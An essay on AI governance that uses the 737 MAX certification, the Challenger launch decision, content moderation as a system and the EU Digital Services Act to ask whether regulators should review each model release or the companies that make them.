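In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The new version had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times during a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, until the pilots lost control. Much the same happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

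The most detailed account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing planned to present MCAS as part of an existing function, to avoid closer certification and more pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to this. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but didn't tell the FAA. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA about the test.

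An international panel of aviation authorities similarly found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had too limited a role, to assess Boeing's work on it properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did the certification work.

The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It also found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models, and that the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An auditor who checked only whether everyone had followed the process might have passed the plane.

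Even good rules let some mistakes through, so the House committee's staff are too quick to infer that the rules must be fundamentally flawed because a compliant plane crashed twice. A better argument is that delegation works if the manufacturer tells the regulator which changes deserve a closer look, and Boeing had a commercial reason to make this change look small. Such errors are most likely where an honest description would cost the company most.

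The FAA's long record of safety under delegation is a reason to keep delegating. More government review might not have solved the problem, because FAA specialists reported cases in which their own managers had overruled them in Boeing's favour. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also limited the FAA's power to delegate findings about critical design features before the agency had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react.

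AI companies describe their own changes too, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update and GPT-5.3-Codex. There is no sign that OpenAI disguised either change the way Boeing disguised MCAS. But the FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, whereas most American AI companies can release a model without anyone's approval.

### The Challenger launch

According to the House committee, people at Boeing concealed information. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that an organisation can make a fatal decision even if its staff follow the rules and hide nothing.

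The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. A presidential commission criticised how NASA had decided to launch, and many people concluded that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to their schedule. Vaughan also expected to find misconduct, but she changed her mind after studying the records.

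Engineers had first seen damage to an O-ring in 1981. The design didn't allow for any, so they investigated, found what looked like a comfortable safety margin, and took the problem through NASA's formal review as an acceptable risk. They did the same when later flights brought more damage. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance". Although each step was properly documented, the staff gradually came to accept damage that would have alarmed them at the start.

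The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. That flight had the worst gas leakage past the booster seals. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, which made cold look like a less likely cause, and the engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts. NASA's managers attacked the argument as they would any weak technical case. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice, and NASA launched at about 36°F. In Vaughan's reading, an engineer's well-founded worry counted for little in that culture unless he could support it with numbers.

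Some critics think this lets the managers off too lightly. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what was really a matter of power, because managers under pressure to launch could overrule their engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the launch recommendation. In *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), he recalls warning NASA that nobody had qualified the boosters for use below 40°F. During the discussion that evening, a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, which is hard to see as part of an ordinary technical review.

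The two readings can be combined. Vaughan explains well how five years of reviews made damaged seals seem acceptable, and her critics explain better what happened in the last few hours. The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 supports her view that the problem went beyond one group of managers. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. Most of the managers had changed by then, but the pressure to keep flying remained, so Perrow could also cite Columbia in support of his view.

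For AI governance, Vaughan's account is a warning that reviews of institutions and reviews of individual decisions can both miss a danger. A compliance audit of NASA in 1985 would have found the required reviews in order. A review of any single launch would probably have repeated the moving-baseline error by comparing the damage with that on previous flights. It would have been more useful to ask why seals designed to suffer no damage were being damaged at all. OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than testers' unease when it launched GPT-4o, which was a milder version of the problem on the evening before the Challenger launch. On Perrow's view, OpenAI's promise to let such unease block a launch will protect people only if the testers, or somebody who listens to them, have the power to enforce it.

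### Millions of posts and one answer

A large social media company decides what to do with millions of posts a day. In "Content Moderation as Systems Thinking" (2022), the law professor Evelyn Douek criticises treating this work like a court's, with a moderator applying a rule to each post and an appeal correcting any mistake. Meta set up an Oversight Board to hear such appeals. The board publishes full reasons in at most dozens of cases a year, out of a vast number of complaints.

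Douek argues that the decisions that matter most come earlier, when a company chooses how sensitive its automatic filters should be, which posts its ranking software spreads, how many moderators speak each language, and which kinds of mistake it prefers to make. If a platform checks ten million posts a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 100,000 mistakes a day. A board that corrects 50 mistakes a year would have almost no effect on that total. Adjusting a filter so that the error rate falls to 0.9% would prevent 10,000 mistakes a day.

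Appeals can also hide a pattern. If the filter wrongly removes 5% of posts in one dialect and about 0.6% of the rest, each user who writes in that dialect sees only her own deleted post. People also can't appeal when their audience has been reduced without their noticing. Douek therefore wants regulators to look at the system. For instance, she would make companies separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who look after the company's business and political interests, keep records of how they reach decisions, and publish annual plans.

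Her argument draws on Jerry Mashaw's *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of an agency that handled more than a million American disability claims a year. Mashaw doubted that hearings and appeals could make such a programme accurate, because only some of the people it wrongly rejected would appeal, and nobody would appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received. He thought good management could do more, through clear instructions, training and regular checks on samples of decisions. He saw this as part of what justice required of the agency, not just a way to save money.

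An obvious objection is that a low error rate is no answer to a woman whose benefits have stopped. She may need the money this month, and whoever took it away also owes her an explanation. Mashaw took the need for an explanation seriously in his later work, which defended procedures that respect people's dignity. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts them off. Six years later, however, the Court decided that disability benefits didn't require a full hearing in advance. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how much an extra procedure would reduce mistakes, and the cost to the government.

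Douek argues that individual appeals get most of the attention and fix little, but she can still accept that people deserve an answer. Appeals can also help improve the system if someone studies them together, since 1,000 complaints in one dialect are a good reason to examine the filter.

### Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires both kinds of scrutiny. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons. All but the smallest companies must also let the user complain for free, and they can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body, but that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

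Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess, every year, the risks their services create for society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take reasonable measures against them. They must pay for an independent audit each year and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

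One provision is unusually relevant to AI releases. A very large platform must assess the risks before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical effect on them, and can't wait for the annual assessment. So a law about systems requires a judgement about a single launch, although the platform makes that judgement itself and doesn't need permission to proceed.

There are too few major model releases for Douek's argument about numbers to apply to them. It applies much better to the safeguards a company runs after release, which refuse requests and block accounts on a huge scale. Reading refusals one by one would not be a practical way to find out whether those safeguards work. But a security researcher whom the software mistakes for a criminal has the same claim to an answer as the woman who lost her benefits, and so does a hospital that a company turns away from a restricted programme.

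### What favours each level

Whether to judge decisions or organisations depends on several features of a field, and in frontier AI those features don't all favour the same choice.

| Feature | Judge each decision if | Judge the organisation if | Frontier model releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of decisions** | There are dozens a year | There are millions | Dozens of major releases, many more updates, and vast numbers of refusals |
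| **Stakes of each** | One mistake could kill many people | Most mistakes are small | Very high for the most capable models, modest for most others |
| **Reversibility** | Nobody can undo a mistake | Somebody can correct it quickly | A company can withdraw an online model, but not published weights or a completed attack |
| **Speed of change** | The product stays the same for years | It changes every few weeks | New versions within months, and updates in between |
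| **What reviewers can see** | Tests of the product predict how it will behave | Records of the company's work reveal more | Both give a partial view |

The first two features favour reviewing each major release. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, and a regulator would have about as many models to consider if ten AI companies each released five important ones a year. That is few enough to review case by case, unlike posts or benefit claims. High stakes also justify spending more on each review. A regulator could leave modest models to ordinary product law, just as shops can sell sandwiches without FDA approval.

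The ability to reverse a decision is easy to overrate, because regulators and companies may be slow to use it. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, but waited until three days after the second. To withdraw a model, an AI company has to notice the problem, recognise how serious it is and accept the commercial loss. How quickly it does this depends on its monitoring and on who has authority to act, so a reviewer who relies on withdrawal as a safeguard also needs to inspect the company.

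Speed is the best argument against copying drug approval. The FDA aims to decide an ordinary application for a new drug in about ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after it started rolling out GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, the company would release about four newer versions during a ten-month review. A regulator could save time by examining once what carries over between models, such as security and the monitoring of staff use, and then testing what is new in each model. The FDA wanted something close to this after Pre-Cert. But somebody has to decide what counts as new, and the MAX shows why that shouldn't be left to the company alone.

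A drug trial with 3,000 patients will probably reveal a harm that affects one in 1,000, but no test of a frontier model gives comparable assurance about a rare catastrophe. Studying the company instead may not help, because evidence about the company can be weak too. The FAA, for example, trusted an organisation whose representatives didn't tell it what they knew. Where both kinds of evidence are weak, the regulator needs its own people inside the company and its own tests of the model.

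Speed is also partly a matter of choice. Drug companies would presumably sell new drugs much sooner if they didn't need approval, and AI companies release models every few months in part because nobody makes them wait. A legislature could slow AI companies down by requiring approval, though hospitals would then wait longer for better defences.
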